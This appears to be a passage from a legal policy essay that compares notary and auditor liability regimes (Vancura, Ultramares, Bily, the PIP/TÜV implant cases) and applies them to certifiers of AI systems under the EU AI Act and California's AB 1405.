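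In *Vancura v. Katris* (2010), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed them. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence at work, but the notary statute makes an employer liable only if it consented to the misconduct. The court reasoned that nobody can consent to something they don't know about. Once Kinko's chose to train its notaries, it had to teach them the statute correctly, and the court found that it had done so. It did not have to teach the stricter practices in the Model Notary Act, recommended rules that Illinois had never adopted.

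That outcome fits a small personal office that anyone can hold. It is harder to justify to the victim, since Kinko's was selling the service and was much better able to pay for mistakes than its clerk.

### Oaths by video

A commissioner's or notary's statement that someone swore an oath has value only because the official was present when it was sworn. Video calls raise the question of how much of that value depends on being in the same room.

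The North Gauteng High Court, Pretoria considered this question in *LexisNexis South Africa (Pty) Ltd v Minister of Justice and Correctional Services* (2024). LexisNexis, which sells a platform for signing documents online, asked the court to declare that "in the presence of" includes a live video link. It argued that a commissioner on a call can still look at an identity document, question the deponent and watch the signature. The judge found this "tempting" but refused the declaration because every dictionary he consulted defined presence as physical.

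South African courts still have discretion to accept an affidavit sworn by video if the parties substantially complied with the rules, and they did so for a deponent who had Covid-19. Mondaq's *Law vs Technology* reports that they also accepted affidavits from deponents in Italy who swore before commissioners in South Africa, and that a Johannesburg appeal court upheld that decision while confirming that presence means physical proximity. Anyone relying on such an affidavit may therefore learn only in court whether the court will accept it.

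LexisNexis appealed and lost in December 2025. Keightley (2025), in *LexisNexis South Africa (Pty) Ltd v The Minister of Justice*, wrote for a unanimous court that the question was hypothetical and that changing the rule was up to the minister. Keightley also objected on practical grounds that a court cannot watch a deponent swear an affidavit, so it relies on the commissioner's presence as a guarantee that the deponent understood and accepted the oath. The order LexisNexis sought would have admitted any video platform, with no evidence about its safeguards.

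The minister's draft regulations of July 2026 would make an oath taken by video as valid as one taken in person. Moonstone's *Minister approves draft regulations for virtual affidavits* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the department expected them to take effect in December. The draft does not require anyone to record the call, and it sets no standard for the platform or for checking identity. If it becomes law in that form, video oaths will be valid, but the appeal court's objection will remain unanswered.

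Most American states have allowed online notarisation and added technical checks. The National Notary Association's *Digitally Disguised* (2024) counted 47 states with laws permitting it, while Sexton (2026), in *Remote closings are increasing, but fraud risks are following close behind*, gives the Mortgage Bankers Association's figure of 45. California may explain part of the gap, because its law permitting online notarisation may not take effect until 2030. The signer typically photographs a driving licence or passport, which a separate company examines for signs of forgery. The signer then answers questions drawn from their credit history and other records, such as what their mortgage balance was last month. Most states require four right answers out of five within two minutes. Under the mortgage industry's model legislation, the platform also records the whole session. MBA NewsLink's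 *Multiple Lines of Defense* says secure storage of transaction records is becoming a baseline expectation.

The recording may be the most useful of these safeguards. In one case from a National Notary Association article, the video of a fraudulent signing showed that the notary had not examined the signer's identity documents properly and had let a second person in the room help with the questions. Her $100,000 insurance policy paid the $75,000 in settlement and legal fees. Vancura had no such video and had to argue over a missing notebook and a middle name. A good record can also protect an honest notary. Another notary in the article had no record of a signing she was accused of handling. The seal was forged and she was cleared, but her defence still cost her insurer $14,000.

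### When the face on the screen is fake

AI-generated impersonation directly threatens this model, because the notary vouches for little beyond the fact that the signer appeared before them. *Digitally Disguised* describes how an attack would work. The impostor builds a moving likeness of the victim from photographs and videos on social media, clones the voice, and feeds both into the call through software that imitates a camera. The impostor must still pass the document check and answer questions about the victim's finances, but a spouse or sibling may know many of the answers. As of mid-2024, the association knew of no attempt to do this in a real notarisation.

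Attacks on other online identity checks have increased since then. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports a finding by Entrust, which sells identity checks, that it detected 165% more deepfakes than in the previous year. Better detection could explain part of that increase, and the figure also covers banks and other online services. Some criminals instead replay genuine videos stolen from the victim. Platforms have begun to respond, and *Secured Signing adds continuous identity checks to remote notarization* (Jadhav, 2026) describes one that now matches the signer's face repeatedly during the session to stop a fraudster from taking over after the real person has passed the first check.

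Meeting in person doesn't remove the problem, since AI also produces convincing forged identity cards. Elise Kessler, a New York property lawyer, told Sexton she would never notarise over video but was just as worried about lenders who pay a stranger $50 to collect signatures at someone's house.

Better fakes also make liability less useful. A notary who skips the document check is plainly at fault, but if a notary follows every step and a perfect fake still gets through, the notary was not negligent, and the homeowner or an insurer bears the loss. Legislators can respond by requiring better checks, which moves much of the responsibility from the notary to the platform. They can also make someone strictly liable for impersonation, but a notary who earns a small fee per signature could hardly afford that liability.

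### Cheap and clear, if people read the certificate

Light regimes let almost anyone get a document sworn quickly at little or no cost. The Illinois Supreme Court declined to raise the standard by judicial decision partly because lower requirements give more of the public access to notaries. A narrow duty also makes fault easy to recognise, because a signer either was in the room or was not. The Bavarian court, by contrast, had to weigh mark-ups and resale intervals to decide whether a notary should have refused a deed.

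Common-law systems rely on penalties and lawsuits afterwards, while civil-law systems rely on scrutiny beforehand. Rivero Silva argues that the evidence does not show common-law systems to be less secure. He points out that English-speaking countries do well in international rankings of the rule of law and that their citizens don't seem especially dissatisfied with notaries public. This is weak support, because such rankings cover whole legal systems and a country can score well with poor notaries. American property buyers and lenders also pay for title insurance, which covers some of the losses that stricter checks might prevent. A study of more than 161,000 title insurance claims, which the National Notary Association cites, found that fraud and forgery accounted for about 40% of claim costs on refinancing. Fraud and forgery claims cost $207,000 each on average, compared with about $30,000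 for other claims. Americans may therefore be spending part of their savings on notaries to buy insurance.

The more serious objection is the expectation gap. Even specialists disagree about what a notary's stamp means, so a homebuyer who sees one has little chance of getting it right. Rivero Silva writes that a notary public does not guarantee that the signer is mentally capable or is signing freely. *Digitally Disguised*, from the notaries' association, lists both among the things that various state laws require a notary to be satisfied of. In a comment under the association's article on refinancing, one notary asked whether she was supposed to check that the documents were accurate, which she had thought wasn't part of the job.

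### A lab that vouches only for a test

Applying this model to AI is an inference from the rules on oaths. Suppose an evaluation lab tests software that reads chest scans. The lab attests only that on 3 March it ran version 4.2 on a named set of 3,000 scans, 300 of them with tumours, and that the software found 282 of the tumours. It declines to judge whether the software is good.

Every part of that statement is either true or false. If the lab's log shows that it ran only 2,000 scans, or tested version 4.1, the hospital can prove the error without hiring an expert to say what a careful auditor would have done. The hospital would still have to show that the error caused its loss. A second lab could run the same scans through the same version and should find about the same number of tumours.

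The lab has to identify the version it tests, much as a notary checks a signer's passport. "Version 4.2" is only a name the developer chose. A lab that holds the software's files can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and print it in the attestation so that a hospital can compare it with the hash of its own copy. A lab that reaches the model over the internet, as evaluators of frontier models often do, receives only the outputs the developer sends back. Like a notary watching a video feed, it can honestly attest only that it tested what the developer presented as version 4.2.

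The online notaries' recording duty would suit AI attestations. A lab could keep every input, output and setting for as long as people can sue, and deposit a copy with someone else so that the record cannot disappear as Albear's notebook did. The employer rule from *Vancura* would be unsuitable because it would make the engineer who signed the attestation personally liable and excuse the lab unless it knew of the misconduct, although the lab chose the methods, set the deadline and collected the fee.

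The narrow statement would not help the patient whose tumour the software missed, because the lab never claimed to have covered her type of scanner and so made no mistake. The hospital's managers would have had to read the list of scanners in the test set and notice that theirs was missing. The attestation also doesn't cover whether finding 94% of tumours is good enough, whether the developer had trained the software on the same scans, or how the next update will perform.

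A developer could also mislead hospitals using only true attestations, by hiring five labs to run five different tests and publishing only the best result. Commissioners of oaths don't have this problem, because swearing an affidavit five times makes it no more convincing. A lab could reduce the risk by listing every test it ran for the client, but it cannot know what other labs found. Only the developer can provide a full list of tests and their results, and it would have a stronger reason to do so truthfully if one of its officers had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the list was complete.

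## The case for letting people who relied on an attester sue

If an auditor approves faulty software for reading chest scans, hospitals and their patients bear most of the loss. The developer is the only party that has a contract with the auditor, and it is unlikely to want to sue. People who favour third-party claims conclude that the law should let those who bear the loss sue the auditor.

Letting people who relied on an audit sue could change what the auditor chooses to test, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that testing the software on one more make of scanner costs $50,000, and that skipping the test creates a one-in-twenty chance of missing a fault that costs hospitals and patients $4 million. The test is worth doing because it prevents an expected loss of $200,000. But if only the developer can sue, and it never does, the auditor saves $50,000 by skipping the test. If the hospitals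 and patients can sue, even a one-in-three chance of their winning raises the auditor's expected liability for skipping the test to about $67,000, so testing is cheaper.

Third-party claims also matter when the client has run out of money, since a hospital with a good claim against a bankrupt developer may recover nothing from it. Foster (2024), in *Legal evolution in the financial realm*, makes a similar argument for investors in England, who rely partly on audited accounts when deciding where to invest. Foster thinks that making auditors owe these investors a duty of care would deter careless audits and let investors claim on the auditors' insurance.

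Part of the argument is a prediction about deterrence. On this view, auditors who are answerable to everyone likely to read their reports may check the accounts more carefully, set stricter standards and supervise their staff more closely, and the audited businesses would bear much of the extra cost. Alexi's *What is the effect of a liability-imposing rule of liability for auditors*, a legal research page, quotes a passage in which California's highest court describes this view, which the court went on to reject.

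Courts developed the rules on when an attester owes outsiders a duty of care largely in lawsuits against accountants. Those lawsuits were not about AI, so any application of the rules to AI auditors is an inference.

### Lenders and investors who trusted the accounts

Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, hired the accounting firm Touche to certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. Touche certified a net worth of $1,070,715.26. Quimbee's case brief *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche* explains that the figure was false because Stern's officers had given the auditors false statements. It adds that Touche knew Stern would show the balance sheet to banks, creditors and shareholders. Ultramares, a lender, could not recover its money from Stern and sued Touche in 1926. A jury awarded it $187,576, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

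In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, New York's highest court ruled that auditors were liable to outsiders for fraud, but only to their client for negligence. Cardozo (1931) reasoned that otherwise one overlooked forgery could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*).

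Under this rule, only the developer could sue an AI auditor for carelessness. Hospitals that relied on the report could not, even if the auditor knew they would read it, because Touche also knew that Stern's creditors would read its audit. The hospitals would need to show something like a lie, for example that the auditor had described tests it never ran.

English law became more generous to people who rely on careless statements in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1964). An advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank gave a favourable reference that turned out to be wrong. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone who makes a careless statement can owe a duty to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The bank still won, because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Foster treats the case as the foundation of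 English liability for careless statements that cause financial loss. A hospital that asks an AI auditor in writing whether the software suits its scanners, and is carelessly told that it does, is in much the same position as the agency, though its claim would be weaker if it had only downloaded the report from the developer's website.

The House of Lords weakened that claim further in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in a company and taken it over, then unsuccessfully sued the auditors, complaining that the audited accounts had overstated the company's profits. A claimant must show that the loss was foreseeable, that the relationship with the auditor was close enough (lawyers call this proximity), and that a duty would be fair and reasonable. Foster identifies proximity as the requirement that investors fail to meet, and most of the hospitals would probably fail to meet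 it too. An AI auditor can easily foresee that hospitals will read its report, but it has no dealings with them.

What an auditor knows can sometimes give it a duty to someone it has never dealt with. In a Scottish case that Foster describes, the Royal Bank of Scotland sued the audit firm Bannerman, with which it had never communicated. The judge held that what the firm had learned during routine audit work was enough to create a duty to the bank, since the firm had not disclaimed one. Audit firms responded by routinely adding disclaimers, and in 2015 an English court accepted that a disclaimer can work against sophisticated commercial readers.

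If an AI auditor's staff came across a draft contract that made a hospital group's purchase conditional on a clean audit, the auditor might owe that group a duty, but it could probably avoid the duty with a one-sentence disclaimer at the front of its report. For third-party lawsuits to make auditors careful, legislators would have to restrict such disclaimers without banning honest statements about scope. Hospitals need statements like "We did not test portable scanners," but "We accept no responsibility to anyone but the developer" gives them no information about the software and removes much of the auditor's reason to test the other scanners properly.

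### The limited class of intended users

American courts can draw on a more precise rule in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Section 552 lets people other than the client sue over careless information, but only if they belong to a limited group the information was meant for. Under the Californian version, as summarised in LexPlug's *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, the auditor must have intended to guide the claimant in a specific, known transaction or a substantially similar one.

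California adopted this rule after trying a wider one. From 1986, an accountant there could be liable to anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable. *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (Lucas, 1992) ended the wider rule. Investors in Osborne Computer had sued the accounting firm Arthur Young, which gave a clean opinion on the company's 1982 accounts showing an operating profit of $69,000. According to the opinion in *Bily*, the investors' expert found more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and calculated that the company had actually lost over $3 million. The expert also concluded that Arthur Young had discovered serious weaknesses in the company's accounting controls and failed to report them to the company's management.

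The California Supreme Court narrowed the duty in *Bily*. The California Court of Appeal's *Industrial Indemnity Co. v. Touche Ross & Co* (1993) confirms that *Bily* expressly overruled the 1986 decision and that accountants are no longer liable to third parties for general negligence. Third parties can still sue for negligent misrepresentation, which the California Court of Appeal's *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998) ties to section 552, but they must have acted in reliance on the misstatement.

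This matters for AI because California is also setting up the most developed system for designating AI auditors, and a court there would probably start from *Bily*. If the developer tells the auditor that the report is for a sale to a named hospital group, that group could sue. Other hospitals that buy the same software on similar terms might also qualify, depending on how broadly a judge reads "substantially similar". A bank that lends to the developer after reading the same report probably could not sue, because the auditor did not intend the report to guide a loan. An applicant rejected by an audited hiring tool would have the weakest claim, because she may never have heard of the audit and so could hardly say that she relied on it.

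One argument for the narrow rule is that the client keeps "effective primary control of the financial reporting process", a phrase from *Bily* that later courts have quoted. The auditor works from what the client supplies, so it seems unfair to make the auditor pay strangers for the client's lies. An AI evaluator that reaches a model only over the internet has even less control. But outsiders want an audit because the client controls the information. If an auditor may accept whatever the client supplies, readers of the audit are paying, through the price of the product, for a check that adds little.

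Cardozo's worry about an indeterminate class also applies less to licensed software than to company accounts. A developer knows which hospitals have bought a licence, so the auditor can ask for the list and set its fee and insurance to match. The amount of liability would still be uncertain, since it depends on how many patients each hospital scans. For a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, a customer list would hardly narrow the class, so Cardozo's objection applies almost in full.

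The most generous option would let any reader sue if their reliance was foreseeable. All two hundred hospitals could then sue, and perhaps the developer's lenders and investors too. An American court opinion reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Economic Harm*, part of a Harvard reader on tort law, calls this test "generally disfavored" and says courts in only two jurisdictions had adopted it.

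In the same opinion, the court drew a distinction that may matter more for AI than any of the tests. It had been strict about financial losses caused by a professional's negligence, but it applied ordinary tort principles when a third party was physically injured. The patient whose tumour went untreated might therefore have a better claim than the hospital, whose loss is mostly financial, even though the hospital studied the report and she never saw it. This makes some sense because a hospital can ask the developer for a warranty, test the software on its own scans or refuse to buy it, and a patient can do none of these. She would still have to prove that a better audit would have changed her outcome, which is difficult if a radiologist also looked at the scan and missed the tumour.

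### What TÜV certified at PIP

The lawsuits over PIP's breast implants tested this kind of claim on a very large scale. *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, an article in the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that almost a million defective implants were sold between 2001 and 2010 and gives an estimate of 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America. More than half of the 30,000 French women with PIP implants had them removed.

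TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants, but did not certify individual implants. It gave this approval in October 1997 and renewed it in 2002, 2004 and 2007. After the EU moved breast implants into a higher risk class, PIP also had to submit its design for approval. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV issued the certificate on 15 March. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), one of several judgments on PIP by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court. The approved design named a medical gel from the American manufacturer Nusil.

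By then PIP had been using a different gel for over a year. The criminal investigation dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. Employees always had warning of audits and hid the unapproved gel beforehand. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the German courts had found that TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

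France's medical safety agency discovered the substitution during an inspection on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation on 30 March and could not compensate the victims of its fraud, so the German certifier became the obvious defendant.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that TÜV's contract was with PIP alone and that certification was not meant to protect patients. It added that including third parties would extend the certifier's liability indefinitely, an objection similar to one Cardozo had made some eighty years earlier. It also found no fault on TÜV's part, because announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious.

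When the case reached the EU's Court of Justice, the judges held instead that certification was meant to protect patients. They said TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits or inspect the manufacturer's records, but that notified bodies must stay alert and, if they come across evidence that a device may not comply, take all the steps necessary to deal with it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), a press release on the ruling, adds that each country may decide whether patients can claim damages, provided its law treats EU-based claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible.

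### Opposite judgments in Germany and France

Germany's Federal Court of Justice then cleared TÜV. According to Langenbucher, the court reasoned that TÜV could rely on the documents PIP supplied and did not have to verify for itself what the implants contained.

French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015 and left the distributors who had sued owing TÜV €90,000 in legal costs, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. The Cour de cassation set that decision aside in 2018. Meanwhile, thousands of women had won a separate case in Toulon. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had upheld TÜV's liability and accepted claims from 13,456 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports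 an award of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.

The French finding of fault rested on a discrepancy between PIP's purchases and its output. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved Nusil gel, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP had deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records but had not added fake purchases of Nusil gel. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The Cour de cassation agreed in May 2023 that the discrepancy was an obvious anomaly and justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud. Calling Nusil to ask how much gel it had delivered would also have been enough.

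TÜV's defence deserves more credit than it usually gets. TÜV argued that PIP bought many raw materials, including other Nusil products, for several kinds of implant. To spot a shortfall, an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel, work out how much each implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Nobody does this without a reason to be suspicious, and TÜV said there was none, since PIP's implants had ruptured at about the same rate as other manufacturers' until late 2009. This would be convincing if the shortfall were ten or twenty per cent, but it is much less convincing when PIP bought none of the gel for a year while production rose sharply.

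In a second judgment on the same day, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation also criticised the auditors' relationship with PIP. The auditors had recorded large, recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. No German court appears to have weighed such evidence in Schmitt's case. Langenbucher describes the two countries as reaching opposite results on the same conduct. TÜV's conduct was the same, but the judges worked from different findings. According to the German record, TÜV had never inspected business records, while according to the French record, its auditors had checked the purchasing department and overlooked what was there. Some of the gap between the countries therefore comes from differences in evidence rather than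 law.

Langenbucher reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since held that patients have no contractual claim against a notified body but may have one in tort, depending on the facts. A German patient who could prove that the body had missed a warning sign might now get further than Schmitt did.

### Thirteen years of litigation

French courts have settled that TÜV was at fault, but much of what it owes is still undecided. The appeal court in Aix had made it pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could have noticed the missing gel only in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this a contradiction. It quashed the ruling, except for the findings on fault and on the role of TÜV's French subsidiary, and sent the rest to the appeal court in Lyon. A woman with an implant that PIP made in 2003 can show that TÜV was careless,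 but she may struggle to show that its carelessness had any connection to her implant.

The Cour de cassation allowed more people to claim. It accepted that the CE mark also creates trust among users outside the EU, so women in Colombia or Venezuela can seek compensation if TÜV's failures allowed sales there to continue. It also accepted a claim from women who had not fallen ill, for the anxiety of living with the risk of a rupture.

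TÜV's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained to AFP that the missing party was PIP, which had committed the deception. A criminal court had convicted PIP's founder of defrauding TÜV. Hers is the best objection to the French outcome, because a certifier that makes one careless mistake can end up paying for someone else's deliberate crime. But an auditor's job includes catching clients who lie. If the client's dishonesty excused the auditor, the auditor would be safest from liability in the cases where people most need it to be careful.

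The 2023 judgments came thirteen years after the discovery, and Coslin said that thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way. The threat of damages may also have worked slowly as a deterrent. The rules on inspections changed well before the courts had finished. The European Commission recommended that notified bodies carry out unannounced audits, although the recommendation created no new legal obligations. Langenbucher traces the later binding requirement to the EU's medical device rules, including the 2017 regulation. That requirement addresses PIP's method of fraud far more directly than damages can, because employees cannot hide the gel before a visit they do not expect.

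### Claims over certified AI

EU law does not yet give a person harmed by certified AI a reliable claim against the certifier. The revised Product Liability Directive covers software developers but not certifiers. The patient whose tumour the software missed could therefore use it to claim compensation from the developer for her injury, and the directive's presumptions would help her where her case depends on facts about the software that only the developer knows.

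The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022 and withdrew it in October 2025. Langenbucher points out that the directive would not have covered certifiers either. The patient therefore has to rely on national law, and her chances may depend on whether she sues in France or Germany.

A person harmed by an AI product may not need the auditor's money if the developer is solvent. Third-party claims would do most to compensate people harmed by the products of small companies that fail, as PIP did. But they could also affect how auditors treat their other clients, because an auditor cannot be sure at the start which clients will still exist in five years.

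The French approach would carry over to AI fairly naturally. Suppose the developer states in its file that it tested the software on six makes of scanner, but the certifier's staff look through an inventory of the test data and find no scans from one of those makes. Like PIP's purchasing records, the inventory would contradict the design the certifier is about to approve. A careful certifier would ask for the missing scans or run its own test.

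However, basing liability on missed warning signs could encourage certifiers to look at less. TÜV's auditors were at fault largely because they had looked at the purchasing records and missed what was in them. A certifier that asks for fewer records will see fewer warning signs and may be harder to sue. A right to sue for missed warnings would therefore work better alongside fixed rules on what an auditor must examine.

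AI certifiers would also have to think about users abroad. A hospital in Bogotá can install the same scan reader as one in Lyon, and may buy it because of the CE mark. After the PIP judgments, a certifier that fails to act on a warning sign could face claims in France from patients on several continents. The number of claimants need not be unlimited, but it could be far larger than the parties expected when they agreed the audit fee.

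The women who sued TÜV also had to prove which implant they had. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence turned away 6,205 of them because their documents did not establish that they carried the model TÜV had certified. A patient harmed by AI would have a similar problem, since the developer may update the software every few weeks and only the hospital or the developer could tell her which version read her scan. Unless the law requires one of them to keep that record and give it to her, she could have a right to sue the auditor but be unable to show that the auditor had tested the version used on her scan.

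## The case for accreditation and supervision

Accreditation means that a public authority decides in advance who may act as an attester, and supervision means that it keeps checking attesters and can withdraw permission. Supporters usually accept that a careless attester should sometimes pay damages, but they doubt that damages do much to improve the next audit. Lawsuits can also take years. France's highest court was still ruling on the PIP implants thirteen years after inspectors found the wrong gel.

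Advance rules also avoid some hard questions about fault. A court cannot find an auditor of scan-reading software negligent without deciding what a careful auditor would have tested, and testing methods are still changing. A rule that bars the auditor from also selling advice to the developer requires no such decision. The authority can enforce it by checking the auditor's invoices, before any patient is harmed.

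### Published methods and short certificates

Langenbucher makes the fullest case for this approach, and starts by arguing that strict liability fits AI badly. Some scholars of financial markets would hold auditors strictly liable to investors, because an auditor and its client cannot bargain away outsiders' claims and because courts would no longer have to work out what reasonable care is. Langenbucher responds that strict liability makes sense when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but an AI auditor usually sees only part of the system and answers a narrow question, such as whether the system is biased. An auditor that had to pay for every failure might also recommend more safeguards than are worth their cost.

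Legislators have mostly avoided strict liability too, even after large accounting scandals. After Enron, the US Congress set up a body to supervise auditors, put clients' audit committees in charge of them and barred them from selling various consulting services, but did not fundamentally change their liability. Germany responded to the fraud at the payments company Wirecard by making auditors liable for larger sums, though only to the company that had hired them. These reforms are weak evidence that supervision prevents more bad audits than lawsuits do, because they reflect what legislators were willing to pass. Langenbucher gives no figures comparing the two.

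Langenbucher proposes instead that auditors publish their testing standards and methods in general terms. For each system, the auditor would issue a short certificate or score that explains what it tested without revealing how the developer met the requirements. For example, an auditor of AI systems that read medical scans might publish a rule that it tests each system on at least 300 scans from each make of scanner, and its certificate for one product might list the six makes whose scans it used. A hospital could check whether its scanner's make was on the list, and a rival auditor could object that 300 scans are too few.

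AI auditors currently publish few of their methods or results, so outsiders have little chance of recognising bad work. Langenbucher concedes that publication has drawbacks. An auditor's methods may be its main commercial advantage, and competitors could copy them. Publication could also turn immature methods into fixed standards. A developer who knows the tests might train its software to pass them, although an auditor could publish its method and keep the test scans secret.

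The short certificate is the weaker half of the proposal, because a score of 92 out of 100 seems likely to widen the expectation gap. Preventing that would require the certificate to name what the auditor left out, which would make it less brief.

### A committee inside the client

Langenbucher also proposes that auditors be accredited and independent of their clients, on the model of the EU's notified bodies. Each client would need a body that oversees AI audits as an audit committee oversees financial ones. An audit committee, ideally made up of independent directors, lets the auditor report problems to someone other than the executives whose work it is examining. The committee also questions the auditor about the quality of the audit.

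For AI, this body would also have to translate between the engineers, lawyers and managers involved in an audit, who may each mean something different by "fairness". Few people both know AI well and are independent of the company, so Langenbucher does not think companies can simply copy the audit committee. A first step would be a specialist AI committee, an internal team or a few board members who act as intermediaries.

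Some large companies have begun to assign this work. Meta has a committee for privacy and product compliance, Citigroup assigns AI to its technology committee, and Lockheed Martin divides it among three committees. Langenbucher cites a review of corporate disclosures in which 40% of companies gave at least one board committee responsibility for AI in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier. But a committee responsible for AI may never meet or challenge an outside auditor. The idea also suits large companies best. The start-up that makes a scan reader may have no independent directors, and its audit is probably the kind that most needs questioning.

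### How the EU chooses notified bodies

The EU's AI Act already contains much of what Langenbucher wants for the attester. Articles 28 to 30 require each member state to have a notifying authority, which assesses applicants, tells the European Commission and the other member states which ones it has accepted, and monitors them afterwards. In Germany this will be the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, and TÜV is a likely applicant. Member states were still designating bodies in May 2026. A designation covers only the types of AI in which the body has shown competence, so competence in medical devices does not qualify a body to certify face recognition.

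Article 31 requires a notified body to have adequate staff, quality management and cybersecurity. The body must be independent of the developer it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. The rule on competitors makes sense because a certifier with ties to a rival could delay a product or learn its secrets. The body's staff may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. The consultancy rule removes a conflict of interest that Langenbucher sees in established audit firms, which may sell advice to the companies they audit.

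If a notified body later finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it can withdraw the certificate. It must give reasons and act proportionately, and the developer can appeal. This power matters more for software than for most other products, because software may change every few weeks.

None of these rules applies to a consultancy that helps a developer assess its own system. Langenbucher treats this as a choice of signals, since a developer who wants more credibility can pay for a notified body. This works only if the hospital's managers know that consultancies and notified bodies operate under very different rules. Designation also doesn't guarantee a reliable certificate, since TÜV was a notified body when it certified PIP.

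Article 31 also requires certifiers to carry liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or is itself directly responsible for the assessment. Langenbucher doubts that the policy must cover outsiders, because the Act gives injured people no right to damages and leaves their claims to product liability law. On this reading, the policy need only cover the certifier's liability to its client. For example, it could compensate a developer whose product was delayed by a year because the certifier wrongly refused a certificate.

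There are also arguments that the compulsory policy should be read to cover injured third parties. The exception for states that assume liability may suggest that the drafters had harm to the public in mind, since a state has less reason to step in over a contract dispute. German courts have also left open the possibility of tort claims against notified bodies, and it would be odd for the policy to exclude a patient who won one. Legislators could settle the question by stating in one sentence that the policy must cover injured third parties, and setting a minimum insured sum would also help.

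### Few systems need one, and not yet

The strict rules for notified bodies protect people only when a developer has to use one. The EU's lawmakers meant to require outside assessment of more high-risk systems, but they scaled back the requirement, partly to avoid making member states set up new bodies in a hurry.

Annex III, one of the Act's two lists of high-risk AI, covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and biometrics, which includes face recognition. Only certain biometric systems on this list can require assessment by a notified body, and only if the developer has not fully applied official technical standards or if none exist. The developer of a hiring tool or a credit-scoring system may assess its own work. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body. The Commission can extend compulsory outside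 assessment to more of Annex III.

Annex I covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, and those laws determine whether the manufacturer needs a notified body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that putting a high-risk AI component into a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers who follow official standards assess themselves, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

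Official standards reduce the work of notified bodies. Some developers must use an outside assessor while standards are missing, but more of them can assess themselves as standards appear. This is defensible if the standards are good, because following a clear standard takes less judgement than deciding what is safe. But then only the developer checks that it followed the standard, at least until a market regulator investigates.

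The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the rules on notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk rules, which those bodies are meant to check compliance with, were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Europe has therefore spent more than a year accrediting certifiers for requirements that do not yet apply.

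Bodies already designated under certain product laws can begin assessing AI without a new designation if the earlier procedure checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They do not have to meet the AI Act's insurance rule to begin, so in the meantime a patient's protection depends on whatever insurance the product law requires.

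Older systems get more time. According to the European Union, if a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it may keep selling that model without new certification as long as the design does not change significantly. A scan reader launched in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without an assessment under the new rules. Software rarely stays unchanged for that long, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

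### California's register of AI auditors

AB 1405 and SB 813 became law in California on 9 September 2026. Of the two, AB 1405 restricts who may work as an auditor. From 2029, auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency before they offer, sell or conduct a covered audit. Under the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they must provide a business name, contact details, any relevant certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a list of the Californian laws under which they work. They must also submit their operating procedure, including the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, though they may redact trade secrets.

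Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. An audit team must collectively have the skills for the audit, but the statute does not require the agency to test this before issuing a registration number. The agency may add professional standards. Until it does, "registered" will mean little more than that the auditor has filled in the forms and paid the fee. The auditor must still display its number on every advertisement for covered audits, while the notice that registration is not an endorsement appears on the agency's website.

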